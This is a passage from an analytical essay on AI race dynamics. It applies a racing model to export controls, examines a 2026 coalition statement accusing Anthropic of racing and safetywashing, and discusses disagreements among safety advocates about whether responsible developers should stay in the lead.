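But export controls may also make rivals more hostile. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer competitors reduces the risk much less if those remaining are more hostile to each other. Suppose export controls cut the number of teams from five to two but raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%, but it would have fallen to zero if enmity had stayed at 0.5. If every team knows every team's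 capability, the chance stays at 67% instead of falling to 42%.

### A statement against one company

CAIS returned to the subject of corporate races in November 2026. The day before Anthropic's stock market debut, CAIS announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first", of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of weakening its safety pledges. Thomas Dietterich, whose 2018 note argued that AI needs reliable human organizations, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that CAIS had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

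Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, which Anthropic's chief executive had signed, this statement names mechanisms, combining an AI race with what the overview called safetywashing. Its remedy is less structural than its diagnosis, because it singles out one competitor and proposes no rule for the others. If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI and Google would still be racing. The statement's organizers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to challenge its reputation, and investors or employees who relied on that reputation might change their minds, but it is a much weaker reason to expect a safer industry.

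Earlier that month, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a dispute among safety advocates. Some want to persuade developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities, while others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. CAIS's campaign against Anthropic rejects the idea that a company's good intentions justify racing. The Action Fund relies on a similar idea when it argues that American leadership will make AI safer. The two positions could be consistent if a democratic government is easier to hold to account than a company, but a lead for the United States would still leave American companies racing one another.
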